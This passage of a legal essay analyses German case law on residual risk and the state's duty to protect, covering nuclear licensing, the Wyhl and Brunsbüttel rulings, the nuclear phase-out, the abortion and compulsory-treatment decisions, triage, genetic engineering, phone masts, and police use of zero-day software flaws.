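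Critics object that the bottom tier does not identify anything. *Grundrechtsschutz, technischer Wandel und Generationenverantwortung* (Lawrence, 1989) argues that calling a risk "socially adequate" only states the result of a value judgement already made, without explaining how the risk fits into the system of fundamental rights and their permitted restrictions. The reasoning can easily become circular, since an authority need not guard against an event because it is a residual risk, and the event is a residual risk because the authority has decided not to guard against it.

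This criticism seems right about the label. It is less damaging to the model as a whole, because "sufficiently likely" in the definition of danger also involves a value judgement, and courts have applied that test for more than a century. But the criticism means that the definition alone cannot decide a case. Much depends on who makes the judgement and whether anyone can check it, which were the main issues in the Wyhl litigation.

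### Wyhl

Wyhl is a village on the upper Rhine where a utility wanted to build a conventional reactor. Opponents occupied the building site for nine months in 1975 (Winter 2012, *Aufstieg und Fall der Kernenergie in Deutschland*). Others went to the administrative court in Freiburg, which revoked the construction permit in March 1977.

The Freiburg judges feared that the pressure vessel, the steel container that holds the reactor core, might burst. Fragments could then break through the outer containment and release radioactive material over a wide area. Experts considered this extremely unlikely, but the court held that the consequences would be so catastrophic that the low probability could not justify the permit. It demanded an additional concrete shield around the vessel. Lawrence classifies this as "absolute safety", which is slightly unfair, since the court asked for a single barrier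 against a specific accident. Still, the court's argument has no obvious limit, because it would always require another barrier if an accident were terrible enough, however improbable. Eleven days later, the administrative court in Würzburg decided that a reactor at Grafenrheinfeld did not need such a shield.

The Kalkar order of 1978 rejected any demand for absolute certainty. In 1982 the higher administrative court in Mannheim reversed the Freiburg decision, and on 19 December 1985 the Federal Administrative Court (*Bundesverwaltungsgericht*), the highest court for such disputes, upheld the permit (BVerwGE 72, 300). The plant was never built, but the 1985 judgment became the leading authority on precaution.

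The judges held that precaution requires the authority to consider even harm that remains possible only because science cannot yet confirm or rule out a causal link. In such cases there is only a suspicion of danger, or what the court called a "potential for concern", and not a danger in the police-law sense. The authority may not rely solely on practical engineering experience. It must also consider safeguards based only on theory and calculation, and make conservative assumptions to allow for gaps in knowledge. The court treated averting dangers and taking precautions as parts of a single statutory requirement, so the decisive boundary in nuclear law is between that requirement and residual risk.

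Wyhl can be reconciled with Kalkar if one distinguishes doubts that scientists can specify from doubts that nobody can. In Kalkar, the Federal Constitutional Court had attributed residual risk to the limits of human knowledge, whereas Wyhl treats gaps in knowledge as a reason for precaution. If radiation biologists disagree about whether a certain dose causes leukaemia, for example, they can describe the disputed mechanism and estimate how bad the harm would be, so the authority has something to guard against. It has nothing comparable for a mechanism that nobody has thought of. Under Wyhl, then, an authority cannot dismiss a hazard as residual merely because nobody has proved it.

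The judgment was much less favourable to the neighbours on judicial review. The court inferred from the structure of the Atomic Energy Act that the executive alone is responsible for identifying and evaluating risks, including deciding which risks people must accept. German lawyers call this the executive's functional reservation (*Funktionsvorbehalt*). A brief against the Biblis reactor, published by the physicians' organisation IPPNW, quotes a court's summary of the rule, which says that judges may not replace the executive's evaluation of scientific disputes, or the risk estimate that follows from it, with their own. They ask whether the authority had enough data and took account of the state of science and technology when it decided.

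The Federal Administrative Court did not make its restraint depend on the rules for expert bodies that Benda had wanted parliament to enact first. Overall, the judgment lowered the proof needed to justify a precaution but made it harder for a neighbour to show that the authority had taken too few precautions. An authority that investigates the science thoroughly will usually win in court, even if it accepts a risk that others would reject.

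### The reactor risk studies

In the same years, German engineers tried to calculate how likely a serious reactor accident was. Using the Biblis B reactor as its model, the German Risk Study for Nuclear Power Plants broke possible accidents down into chains of failures, estimated the probability of each link and added up the results. The first phase, published in 1979, put the frequency of a core melt at roughly once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. The second phase, in 1989, found that accident sequences the safety systems could not control would occur about 3 times in 100,000 years of operation.

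These figures look tiny for a single plant in a single year, but they add up over a whole fleet. If *f* is the yearly frequency, *N* the number of reactors and *T* the number of years, the chance of at least one such event is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^(N × T)

Twenty reactors running for 30 years accumulate 600 reactor-years. At a frequency of 3 in 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one core-damage event is about 1.8%, assuming that the reactors are equally safe, fail independently and do not change over time. Twenty is a realistic number, since Lawrence counts 19 West German reactors at the end of 1985. For a single reactor, the chance over the same 30 years is about 0.09%, or one in 1,100.

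The difference between these two results matters because a judge who reviews a permit looks at only one plant. Lawrence reports the complaint that, as a result, neither the authorities nor the courts were monitoring how the total risk grew as the country built more reactors. Nuclear power's share of the public electricity supply rose from about 9% in 1975 to 36% in 1985. Even if a court finds the residual risk added by each permit acceptable, nobody may have considered the total.

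The courts have never used such figures to set a fixed limit, such as one in a million per year, below which every risk counts as residual. One of several good reasons is that the estimates depend heavily on what the engineers include. The frequency of 3 in 100,000 counts every sequence that defeats the safety systems, even though the operators may still be able to prevent a melt. According to the technical half of Roller (2002), *Risikovorsorge außerhalb des Störfallspektrums*, a report by the reactor-safety company GRS and the lawyer Gerhard Roller, the 1989 study found that in most such cases there is still enough time to save the core by improvising with existing equipment. Once the engineers took these emergency measures into account, their estimate fell to about 4 in a million. The 1.8% in the example then becomes roughly 0.2%, whereas the 1979 figure would give almost 6%. The same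 reactor could therefore fall above or below a fixed limit depending on the method of calculation.

A damaged core also does not necessarily harm anyone outside the plant, because the containment may hold. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not determine how much risk is too much, which is a value judgement. Under Wyhl the executive makes that judgement, so a court that set its own numerical limit would have taken over a decision it had just said was not its to make.

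The numbers in German nuclear law are limits on radiation doses. Benda cites the rule of 30 millirem for normal operation, and for certain accidents the law caps the dose that a plant's design may allow. The Federal Administrative Court treats such values as the outermost limit of the required precaution, so a neighbour can insist on them but has no right to a further reduction. These limits work well for accidents that engineers choose in advance and design against, but they don't set how improbable an accident must be before designers may leave it out.

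### Terrorist attacks and Brunsbüttel

The frequency of attacks is even harder to estimate, because attackers choose their target and adapt to its defences. German courts faced this problem after the attacks of September 2001, in a case about a store for spent fuel beside the Brunsbüttel reactor. In November 2003 the Federal Office for Radiation Protection allowed the operator to keep up to 80 casks there for 40 years. A man who lived about six kilometres away sued, arguing that terrorists might crash an aircraft into the building or fire armour-piercing weapons at the casks, and that the resulting radiation could exceed the limits for accidents.

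The higher administrative court in Schleswig dismissed his claim in January 2007. It accepted that the operator had to guard against terrorism, but held that this obligation served only the public as a whole. It reasoned that terrorists want to frighten the population or coerce the state, so the rule protected no definable group of neighbours. The operator went further and argued that the Atomic Energy Act did not cover such attacks at all. Even if it did, the operator argued, neighbours could not demand protection against the attacks because these were part of the residual risk.

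On 10 April 2008 the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2008) set the judgment aside and sent the case back. The Act requires the necessary protection against disruptive acts and other interference by third parties. The judges relied on Kalkar's idea of dynamic protection to read these words broadly, so that protection could keep pace with new kinds of threat. As with accidents, they required that harm be practically excluded. They also held that the reach of the radiation determines who is affected, whatever the attackers' motives, and that the number of other people exposed does not change each individual's risk.

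A neighbour who wants to rely on this protection must describe a course of events that reveals a gap in the security arrangements. Those events must be likely enough that the authority may not class them as residual risk, and their consequences must be ones that could exceed the outermost limit of required precaution. If he succeeds, he can demand the necessary level of protection, but not a particular measure such as a thicker wall. The need to keep security plans secret may restrict what a court can examine, but the judges did not accept it as a reason to refuse review altogether.

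The operator's argument had some support in an earlier ruling. In 1997 another panel of the same court had drawn the line at the "design basis", the set of accidents that a plant must be built to withstand, and assigned the remaining, "hypothetical" accidents to residual risk. The 2008 panel refused to count everything beyond the design basis as residual risk. The history of reactor safety supports that refusal, since engineers had for decades guarded against events that the 1997 definition would have allowed them to ignore. According to the GRS report, the Reactor Safety Commission, an advisory body, recommended in the 1970s that plants be able to withstand aircraft crashes and chemical explosions, even though it considered both too rare to belong to the design basis. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, operators added measures to prevent a core from melting or to limit the consequences.

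The authority may still class a particular attack scenario as a residual risk if it has investigated and evaluated the risk without error, and courts review that decision with the same restraint as in Wyhl. The 2008 ruling only prevented the authority from excluding deliberate attacks as a category before examining them.

On 19 June 2013 the Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht (2013) revoked the store's permit because it found that the authority had not properly investigated the effects of a crash by an Airbus A380, the largest airliner, or of modern armour-piercing weapons. The court did not find that the store was unsafe. The Federal Administrative Court confirmed the result in January 2015, as the newsletter Strahlentelex reported. The casks stayed in the building under an order from the *Land* regulator because there was nowhere else to put them.

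The A380 was not yet in service when the authority granted the permit in 2003, so it matters how far ahead an authority must look. In *Atomrechtliche Genehmigung; Aufbewahrung von Kernbrennstoffen aus dem Kernkraftwerk Unterweser im dazugehörigen Standortzwischenlager* (2012), a case about a similar store, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht held that the authority must consider foreseeable developments if there are enough data for at least a rough evaluation. The rule seems sensible, but it favours an authority that has collected little data, unless a court treats the failure to collect it as an error in itself.

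VGH München's *Urteil v. 08.04.2024* (2024), on the store at Gundremmingen, shows how narrow the opening is. It held that the executive's reservation extends to choosing which attack scenarios a store must withstand. If the authority's investigations meet the state of science and technology and it has based its evaluation on them, a court may review that evaluation only for arbitrariness. Brunsbüttel therefore helps a claimant who can point to a weapon or an aircraft that the authority overlooked much more than one who merely thinks the authority should have been more cautious.

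### The nuclear phase-out

Parliament can also change the law to stop tolerating a residual risk that the courts have accepted. In 2002 it decided to phase out nuclear power and set a quota for how much more electricity each plant could produce. At the end of 2010 a new majority extended the plants' lives by an average of twelve years. Three months later a tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan and three reactor cores melted. By August 2011 parliament had cancelled the extension and set a closing date for each plant.

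The energy companies argued that this was irrational because nothing had changed in Germany and parliament had accepted the same residual risk only months before. The Bundesverfassungsgericht largely rejected this argument in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) (BVerfGE 143, 246). It accepted that Fukushima had revealed no new dangers in German reactors, but held that parliament may seek to eliminate a residual risk even if the only reason is a political reassessment of its willingness to bear that risk. Whether to permit a high-risk technology is "first of all a political decision", which may depend heavily on whether society accepts the technology. Parliament may therefore respond to an event that changes only the public's awareness of a risk.

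The Court called the twelve years a very considerable reduction in risk but gave no figure. For the seventeen reactors then licensed, they amount to about 200 reactor-years. At the 1989 frequency of 3 in 100,000 per reactor-year, before emergency measures, the chance that the safety systems would fail to control an accident is roughly 0.6%. Someone could reasonably consider this small, but the judgment leaves parliament free to decide that it is too high.

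That freedom is limited, because a serious interference with fundamental rights needs weighty reasons, and these must rest on dangers or risks that are realistically recognisable in the public's fears. The judges added that a mere wish to follow public opinion will often not justify a sudden change of policy that devalues investments made in good faith. They allowed parliament to withdraw the 2010 extension without general compensation, because the extension was a political concession that the companies had done nothing to earn. They were stricter about the 2002 quotas and about investments the companies had made in reliance on the extension.

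Parliament is not obliged to reduce a residual risk just because it can do so easily. The Court did say that the phase-out served to protect life and health under Article 2(2), but the companies had invoked their own defensive rights, so the judges had to decide whether parliament had a legitimate reason for restricting property. A purpose can be legitimate without being compulsory. For example, parliament may lower the speed limit on country roads to save lives, but that doesn't mean the old limit was unconstitutional. And if the duty to protect also required the state to remove residual risk, nothing would be left of the Kalkar ruling that citizens must bear it.

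The text of the constitution also supports this view. In 1988 the Social Democrats in the Bundestag asked the Constitutional Court to declare the commercial use of plutonium incompatible with the right to life. Wagner, of the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, replied in *Verfassungswidrige Plutoniumnutzung?* (Wagner 1989) that the Basic Law lists the peaceful use of nuclear energy among the subjects on which the federation may legislate, which implies approval in principle. A list of powers is weak grounds for approving any particular reactor, and the same entry mentions protection against nuclear dangers. But it makes it difficult to argue that the constitution forbids the technology outright.

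Under the 2016 reasoning, parliament may therefore keep a risky technology or give it up. The 2010 extension was as much a political decision as its repeal, and the Court did not suggest that parliament had violated anyone's right to life by granting it. A citizen who wants the state to end a residual risk has to win a political majority for doing so, unless she can show in court that the risk is not residual or that the protection against it falls below the constitutional minimum.

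## When is state protection constitutionally insufficient?

The Federal Constitutional Court worked out the minimum protection the constitution requires in cases about aircraft noise, chemical weapons and abortion. It now finds a breach of the duty to protect only if the state has taken no precautions, has taken measures that manifestly cannot work, or has fallen significantly short of the goal of protection. Complainants have rarely shown any of these.

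### Aircraft noise and the duty to revise

Residents near Düsseldorf airport went to the Court in 1972, a year after parliament passed an Aircraft Noise Act that they considered too weak. On 14 January 1981, the First Senate agreed that the duty to protect physical integrity covers aircraft noise. It also took up Kalkar's idea that parliament may have to reconsider an earlier decision, and applied it to a law that no longer protects people adequately because circumstances have changed. Lawyers call this the duty to revise (*Nachbesserungspflicht*).

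But the Court limited its own review of that duty. In Starck's summary, turning a duty to protect into law often requires compromise, which the judges, like the dissenters of 1975, left to parliament. They would step in only if the old law had evidently become untenable and parliament had still done nothing, or had made plainly mistaken corrections. They committed themselves to this restraint only where interests of the highest rank are not at stake.

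In its 1981 order on aircraft noise, the Bundesverfassungsgericht ruled against the residents, relying partly on evidence that the state had studied the noise and taken it seriously. Parliament did not overhaul the 1971 Act until 2007. The revised Act requires an evaluation, and the Bundesregierung (the federal government) has since published its first report. Because the 1981 order set no deadline, a state that keeps studying a problem can avoid a finding of breach for a long time.

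### Chemical weapons and evident failure

In the 1980s the United States stored nerve gas in West Germany, and the West German government refused to say where. People who lived or worked between 2 and 33 kilometres from suspected sites complained that an accident or sabotage could kill them. They estimated the stock at 1,000 tons or more of sarin and VX. They wanted the government to have the weapons removed or, failing that, to ensure better safety measures and tell the local disaster authorities what was stored and where.

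In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Chemical Weapons Storage* (1987), the Second Senate did not require them to prove that they lived near a depot, since secrecy made this impossible. It did require them to show conclusively that the state had taken no protective measures at all, or that its measures were manifestly "entirely unsuitable or completely inadequate". Anyone who demands one particular measure must also show that nothing else would do. The complainants could name no incident in which the weapons had endangered the public, and they had not answered the government's detailed account of its safety measures. The Court therefore dismissed this part of their case as inadmissible, before it reached the question of whether the protection was good enough. (They also challenged parliament's consent to the storage. That complaint failed on its merits, and the judges added that national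 defence can justify exposing people to a higher risk than a civilian plant may.)

One of the eight judges, Ernst Gottfried Mahrenholz, dissented on disaster planning. He argued that the German authorities could not plan an evacuation around depots whose location they did not officially know. A gas cloud might reach Mannheim before anyone had handed out masks, and doctors would not know which poison they were treating. The majority thought that the American forces might deal with the source and warn the population, while the *Länder* followed their general disaster plans. Mahrenholz replied that Seveso, Chernobyl and the Sandoz fire near Basel had all happened despite safety measures that people had considered sufficient. His argument seems stronger. The majority showed that some help would probably arrive, which is enough under a test of complete inadequacy, but gave little reason to think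 it would arrive in time.

Starck notes that the First Senate used essentially the same test in its 1988 ruling on traffic noise, again without success for the complainants.

### The second abortion judgment

Reunification left Germany with two abortion laws, because East Germany had allowed abortion on request in early pregnancy. In 1992 parliament passed a single law for the whole country. It declared an abortion "not illegal" in the first twelve weeks if the woman had received counselling and a physician performed it. Bavaria and 249 members of the Bundestag challenged the law.

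On 28 May 1993 the Second Senate of the Federal Constitutional Court adopted the prohibition of insufficient protection (*Untermaßverbot*). The legislature chooses the form of protection, but that protection must be effective, appropriate in view of competing interests, and based on careful fact-finding and defensible assessments. The court added that its chemical weapons order should not be read to mean that any measure satisfies the duty to protect human life as long as it is "not entirely unsuitable or completely inadequate".

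Applying this test, the judges accepted the reform's main idea of relying on counselling instead of punishment in early pregnancy. Abortion had remained widespread under every earlier criminal law, and in the first weeks often only the woman knows of the pregnancy, so the state can hardly protect the unborn without her cooperation. But the judges objected to calling such abortions "not illegal" and found the counselling rules too weak. Until parliament passed new rules, the Court imposed its own. These required counselling that encouraged the woman to continue the pregnancy, at least three days between counselling and abortion, and licensed counselling centres with no financial interest in performing abortions.

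The judges also struck down parliament's abolition of the national abortion statistics. This decision gives the duty to revise some practical effect, because parliament cannot tell whether its law is failing if it collects no figures.

The 1993 test is worded more strictly than the 1987 test, but on the central question the outcome was more lenient than in 1975. In 1993 the Court accepted the kind of forecast about counselling that it had rejected in 1975, because parliament could point to decades of disappointing experience with criminal law.

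### The formula in use today

Under the Court's current formula, any one of three grounds is enough to find a breach, and the Court has used this wording in cases as different as medical treatment and climate law. The solvent plant described earlier can illustrate all three.

State protection is insufficient if the state has taken no precautions at all. If no law limits the vapour a plant emits and no authority may inspect the plant, a court need not judge how well any measure works. But a government can usually cite some law, such as the general ban on causing bodily harm, so the outcome often depends on whether the court counts general law as protection against the particular danger.

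Protection is also insufficient if the measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate. An order to install a dust filter would be an example, because the solvent is a gas and passes straight through. If chemists disagree about whether the filter works, its failure is not manifest.

Finally, the measures may achieve something but fall significantly short of the goal. A filter that removes a tenth of the vapour doesn't protect the neighbours if their health requires removing nine tenths. To apply this ground, a court has to know the goal. The Basic Law does not state one for solvents, so the court must infer it from the rank of the interest and the seriousness of the danger, or take it from a statute. As late as 2007, Gerhardt described the standard by the first two grounds alone, so this one seems to have had little influence on how the Court then understood its review.

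Both the significant-shortfall ground and the 1993 test allow a court to reject protection that works to some extent, but the 1993 test also covers how parliament reached its decision. If parliament chose the filter without asking anyone whether the vapour was harmful, the neighbours could point to that failure under the 1993 test, even if incomplete evidence makes a significant shortfall hard to prove. Mosbacher observes that the Court has applied the stricter 1993 test only occasionally, and that even under this test the legislature has more freedom than when it must justify interfering with a right.

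### Does the prohibition add anything to proportionality?

Claus-Wilhelm Canaris, a private-law scholar, used the idea of a prohibition on insufficient protection in a 1984 article. He argued that the law between private parties, like a statute on a dangerous plant, must neither interfere too much with one side's rights nor protect the other side too little, and that the legislature has room to choose between these limits. Josef Isensee took up the idea, and the Court cited him when it adopted the prohibition in 1993.

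Starck, like Karl-Eberhard Hain before him, doubts that there are two separate limits. A restriction is proportionate only if it is suitable, no milder measure would work equally well, and the burden is reasonable. Starck argues that an unsuitable measure violates both limits, since it restricts freedom without protecting anyone. The two limits also seem to meet at the mildest effective measure, because anything weaker would not protect and anything stronger would be excessive. If the only effective measure imposes an unreasonable burden, the state must forgo that protection.

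This argument works only if the goal is already fixed. Suppose the constitution requires a plant to cut its vapour emissions by at least 40%, and a cut of more than 80% would burden the company unreasonably. One filter removes 50% of the vapour and a more expensive one removes 70%. The cheaper filter is the mildest effective measure if parliament aims for 45%, but only the more expensive one is effective if it aims for 65%. Proportionality determines which filter is right for each aim, but only the constitutional minimum rules out an aim of 10%. Starck himself concedes that proportionality cannot be used to test protection that restricts nobody's rights, and that where no statute exists, a court can only establish that the state owes protection.

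Others want courts to make more use of proportionality when they review duties to protect, so that the state would have to justify a gap in protection by the competing interests. Mosbacher cites Wolfram Cremer and Christian Calliess among them. Dietrich Murswiek reaches a similar result by arguing that if the state allows a company to endanger its neighbours, it forces them to tolerate the danger, which amounts to an interference by the state itself. The Mülheim-Kärlich decision of 1979 had similarly called for standards no less strict than those for statutes that infringe fundamental rights. Starck objects that the absence of a public-law ban does not oblige anyone to put up with harm, because private law already forbids it. His objection is a good one where a victim can sue, but much weaker where an official permit blocks the claim or the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate.

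### Compulsory medical treatment

In the law on treating patients against their will, the two limits lie at different points. The Federal Constitutional Court (2011) set an upper limit in the case of a man confined in a psychiatric hospital. The state may force treatment on a confined person to achieve the purpose of the confinement only if illness prevents him from understanding that he needs it or from acting on that understanding. Treatment must also be a last resort with good prospects of success, and its burden must not be out of proportion to the expected benefit. A statute must clearly set out these conditions and the procedure.

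Five years later the Court identified a lower limit in the case of a woman with a psychosis who could no longer walk and who refused treatment for breast cancer. German law allowed compulsory treatment only for patients confined in an institution, and a court could not order her confinement because she was unable to leave anyway. Such patients could not receive even urgently necessary treatment against their will, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Allowing coercive medical treatment only in respect of persons under custodianship* (2016). In its *Order of the First Senate of 26 July 2016* (2016), the Court held that the duty to protect requires the state to make compulsory treatment possible, as a last resort, for people under a custodian who lack mental capacity and face an imminent risk of considerable harm to their health. It ordered parliament to close the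 gap without undue delay.

Some compulsory treatment falls between the upper and lower limits, so the constitution permits it but does not require it. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 8 June 2021* (2021) considered confined patients who are dangerous to others. A patient can decide about his own rights but not about other people's, so parliament may allow treatment to protect them, under strict conditions. The ruling did not oblige parliament to do so. If the two limits always coincided, parliament would have to allow every form of compulsory treatment that the constitution permits.

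A legislature can have little room between protecting too little and interfering too much. After the 2016 order, Parliament closed the gap in protection with a law that allowed compulsory treatment only during a hospital stay. In November 2024 the Court held this restriction partly unconstitutional because it interfered too much with some patients' rights. Forcing a patient into hospital can cause avoidable harm if her care home could provide treatment of nearly the same standard.

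### Triage

During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine people with disabilities and illnesses complained that no law told doctors how to choose between patients if intensive-care beds ran out. Professional guidelines recommended giving priority to those most likely to survive treatment, and the complainants feared that doctors might unintentionally treat a disability as a sign of poor prospects. On 16 December 2021 the First Senate agreed that parliament had breached its duty by doing nothing, although no complainant had yet had to compete for a bed. It based the duty on the ban on disability discrimination in Article 3(3) of the Basic Law, and found that parliament had to act because life was at risk.

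The Court left the choice of safeguards to parliament, which could regulate the criteria or the procedure, for example by requiring a second doctor. Parliament passed a triage law in 2022. Doctors then complained that it restricted their professional freedom, and in 2025 the Court declared the main provisions void because the federation had no power to enact them. People with disabilities could thus still be without protection four years after the Court found it missing.

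### What the successful cases share

The two abortion judgments, the 2016 order and the triage order each concern a group that a court can easily identify and whose members cannot defend themselves: unborn children, patients without mental capacity and unconscious patients in intensive care. People who live under a flight path are also easy to identify, but they can usually lobby, sue the airport or move away, though often at considerable cost.

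The defect was also visible in the law. In 2016 the statute covered confined patients but not those in open wards, and in 2021 there was no statute on triage. The judges could therefore find a breach without deciding how much noise or pollution is too much. The abortion judgments fit this description less well, since in both the Court examined whether a whole system of protection would work.

Only one of the four cases, on triage, began as a constitutional complaint. *Land* governments and members of the Bundestag brought the abortion cases, and the Federal Court of Justice referred the question about compulsory treatment. None of these three was subject to the burden that the neighbours of the chemical weapons depots failed to meet. This can only partly explain the outcomes, because Kalkar was also a referral and failed, while the triage complainants succeeded despite having to meet that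 burden.

Complaints that ask for a stricter version of an existing rule usually fail. Gerhardt lists chamber decisions on unsuccessful complaints about the alcohol limit for drivers, the general speed limit and peak ozone levels (all 1995), and about radiation from a mobile-phone mast (2002). A lower speed limit would very probably save lives, but the state already regulates speed, licenses drivers and inspects cars, so nobody can say that it has done nothing or that its measures are useless.

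Scientific agreement helped the successful cases, although it was never complete. In 1975, experts disagreed about whether counselling would reduce the number of abortions, but they did not dispute that an abortion ends a life. In the 2016 case, nobody doubted that untreated cancer kills. When the danger itself was disputed, as in the mobile-phone mast case, complainants first had to persuade the Court that exposure within the legal limits was harmful.

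## What is owed when science is unsure that a technology harms?

Most of the successful challenges concerned dangers that nobody disputed. With a new technology, experts may disagree about whether it is harmful, or the harm may depend on someone misusing it. In cases about genetic engineering, phone masts and software flaws, German courts have usually let the legislature decide how to respond to such uncertainty. Parliament may restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful, but citizens can rarely force it to do so.

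### The Hessian order of 1989

In the late 1980s the chemical company Hoechst planned to make human insulin in Frankfurt with genetically modified bacteria. West Germany had no statute on genetic engineering, so the authorities approved the plant under the general law on industrial pollution. Neighbours objected, and on 6 November 1989 the higher administrative court of Hesse halted the project (8 TH 685/89). It held that nobody may build or operate a genetic engineering plant until parliament has expressly permitted the technology.

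The court relied on Kalkar for the duty to protect and for the rule that parliament must make the essential decisions itself. Parliament had decided to allow nuclear power but had never made such a decision about genetic engineering.

Critics objected that this turned freedom into a matter of permission. A company can normally do something new without a statute authorizing it, while the state needs a statute to stop it. In *Die Freiheit, Wissen zu schaffen zur Minderung der Last des Nichtwissens*, the lawyer Bickenbach sets out this principle while criticizing a later ruling, and traces it to Locke and Kant. Individual freedom is unlimited in principle and the state's power to restrict it is limited, so the state must justify any restriction even when knowledge is incomplete.

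The objection seems right. If the Hessian reasoning applied generally, parliament could ban any invention with unknown risks by doing nothing. Hoechst did need a permit anyway, and the Mülheim-Kärlich decision had held that a state which licenses a dangerous plant shares responsibility for it. But that responsibility is a reason to apply the existing permit rules strictly, not to suspend them until parliament acts. The order soon lost its practical importance, because the Genetic Engineering Act came into force in 1990.

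### The genetic engineering judgment of 2010

In 2004 parliament made the Act much stricter, partly to protect farmers who want to keep modified genes out of their crops. Anyone who plans to grow an approved modified crop must notify a federal register at least three months before sowing, and the location is published online. Growers must also take precautions against the crop spreading. If pollen still reaches a neighbour's field and he can no longer sell his harvest as organic, he may be entitled to compensation even if nobody was at fault.

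The government of Saxony-Anhalt asked the Constitutional Court to strike these rules down. It argued that further precautions were unnecessary because the authorities had already vetted every approved crop, and that growers could not calculate the liability risk and probably could not insure against it. The Court upheld all the rules in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 November 2010* (BVerfGE 128, 1). It reasoned that an approval is only a forecast and cannot rule out unforeseen harm, so parliament may also require care after approval.

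Parliament had assumed that genetically modified organisms carry a "basic risk" (*Basisrisiko*), and the Court accepted this assumption as within parliament's margin of appreciation. In Bickenbach's summary, the Court held that while the science remains unresolved, parliament needs no empirical proof that the organisms or their offspring are dangerous.

The judgment also introduced the special duty of care that the Court later took up in climate law. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010), genetic engineering intervenes in the elementary structures of life, and its consequences, including the spread of modified material in the environment, are difficult or impossible to reverse. Because scientists had not yet conclusively assessed the long-term effects, the legislature had "a particular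 duty of care". It had to balance the competing rights and comply with Article 20a of the Basic Law, which obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations.

The Court did not say what would breach this duty. Here the duty helped parliament, since the applicant wanted looser rules. The judges came closest to describing a minimum when they discussed the accidental offspring of plants from field trials, which the Act covered. They observed that parliament would have risked failing in its responsibility to protect natural resources if it had left them out. They did not go as far as saying that a weaker law would have been unconstitutional, but the remark suggests that the duty could also count against a legislature that does too little.

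The Court also recognized limits to caution. It pointed out that the Act does not demand precautions that are absolutely certain to work, a requirement that could amount to a ban on crops that the law permits. Growers need only prevent the crop from spreading where possible and otherwise keep the spread to a minimum.

Bickenbach's main objection is that people can learn about the risks of modified plants only through research and trials. If parliament may burden that research because too little is known, it can prolong the lack of knowledge that justifies the burden. He thinks the liability rule works like a prohibition in practice. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that freedom of research covers outdoor trials and that such research is of great public value. But it noted that trials of unapproved organisms may be especially risky, because researchers may not yet know how the organism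 works or what harm it does. The court found it defensible for parliament to believe that research could continue under strict liability. This answers Bickenbach only if parliament was right. If field trials stop, parliament loses much of the evidence it would need to judge whether its rules are still justified.

Kluth (2012), in *Das Gentechnik-Urteil*, questions whether the Court had an accurate picture of the science. The association InnoPlanta commissioned his study, and he was also a judge at the constitutional court of Saxony-Anhalt, the *Land* that had brought the case. His criticism still deserves an answer, because a court that lets parliament rely on scientific uncertainty should check that the uncertainty is real. But much of the judgment would stand even if he were right. A farmer who loses his organic label loses money whether or not the pollen is dangerous, and Kluth himself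 argues that the rules on the coexistence of different kinds of farming rest entirely on social and economic grounds.

### Phone masts and hypothetical harm

In the phone mast case, a citizen wanted stricter rules because he feared that a mast's electromagnetic fields might be harmful even below the limits set by federal ordinance. The state defended the existing rules. According to a Bundestag document, Germany's radiation protection commission had concluded in September 2001 that the limits gave sufficient protection against proven health hazards. On 28 February 2002 a chamber of the Constitutional Court rejected the citizen's complaint (1 BvR 1676/01).

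The chamber held that it could object to the limits only if they were evidently inadequate to protect health. Nobody could show this while there was no reliable evidence on whether lower limits would help. The chamber added that the state has no duty to take precautions against purely hypothetical hazards.

The Court also explained why a court should not try to settle the scientific question itself. In a passage quoted in the newsletter Elektrosmog-Report (2002), it reasoned that individual studies cannot give a coherent picture of a complex hazard when the science is unsettled. A competent assessment requires experts from several disciplines to keep reviewing all the research, and a court cannot do this by taking evidence in a single dispute.

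This is a good argument about what courts can do. A judge who heard two opposing experts in 2002 would have had to choose between them, and the ruling could have been out of date within a year. But the argument justifies leaving the question to the government only if the government keeps reviewing the research, and a complainant would have a better case against one that had stopped. In this case the government had commissioned the 2001 assessment after a public forum on the subject. It had also committed itself to the precautionary principle for electromagnetic fields, which was more than the chamber required.

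The order is harder to reconcile with Wyhl, which required the authorities to consider harm that science could neither confirm nor rule out. People living near a mast may face the same uncertainty. But the Atomic Energy Act requires precaution against such harm, whereas the complainant in 2002 had to rely on the constitution. He would have had a better chance if parliament had set an equally strict standard for masts.

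The chamber's phrase "purely hypothetical" clearly covers a fear that no study supports and excludes an effect that many laboratories have reproduced, but it is unclear whether it covers a risk suggested by a few disputed studies. The chamber's reasoning about the limits of judicial fact-finding applies to such a risk too, so a complainant who has some evidence, but not a settled body of it, will probably also lose.

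### Software flaws that only the state knows about

A flaw in widely used software presents a different kind of uncertainty. Experts may agree on exactly what an attacker could do with it, but nobody knows whether a criminal will find it before the manufacturer does. Until the manufacturer discovers the flaw, programmers call it a zero-day vulnerability, because the manufacturer has had no days to fix it.

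The police law of Baden-Württemberg allows officers to install surveillance software on a device and read messages before the device encrypts them. One way to install it is through a zero-day vulnerability. Four individuals and three organisations complained that this gives the police a reason to keep such flaws secret, which leaves everyone else who uses the flawed software exposed. They wanted a law that stopped the police from exploiting the flaws they knew about or, failing that, a procedure for deciding what to do about each one. They did not ask the authorities to search for flaws.

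The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 8 June 2021* (2021) bases a duty to protect users on the privacy of telecommunications under Article 10(1) and the right to the confidentiality and integrity of IT systems, not on the right to life. The state has a general responsibility to help keep such systems secure. This becomes a specific duty when an authority knows of a flaw unknown to the developer, because the damage could be great and users cannot protect themselves.

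The duty does not prohibit the police from using such flaws, and they need not report every one immediately. But the law must make them weigh, in each case, the risk that others will learn of the flaw against the expected benefit of the surveillance. They must report the flaw to the developer unless the interest in keeping it open outweighs the risk.

This is unusually specific for a duty to protect, since the Federal Constitutional Court prescribed both the factors to weigh and the default outcome. The facts help explain why. The authority already has the information needed to remove the danger, and its power to spy gives it a motive to withhold that information. The Court also saw a risk that outsiders would sell the authorities newly found flaws that they might otherwise have reported to developers.

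The complaint was nevertheless inadmissible, for two reasons. The complainants had not substantiated a breach, because anyone who alleges one must outline the existing legal framework and explain why it falls short. They had not dealt adequately with four sets of rules that might already have helped:

- a clause in the police law requiring officers to protect the surveillance method from unauthorised use
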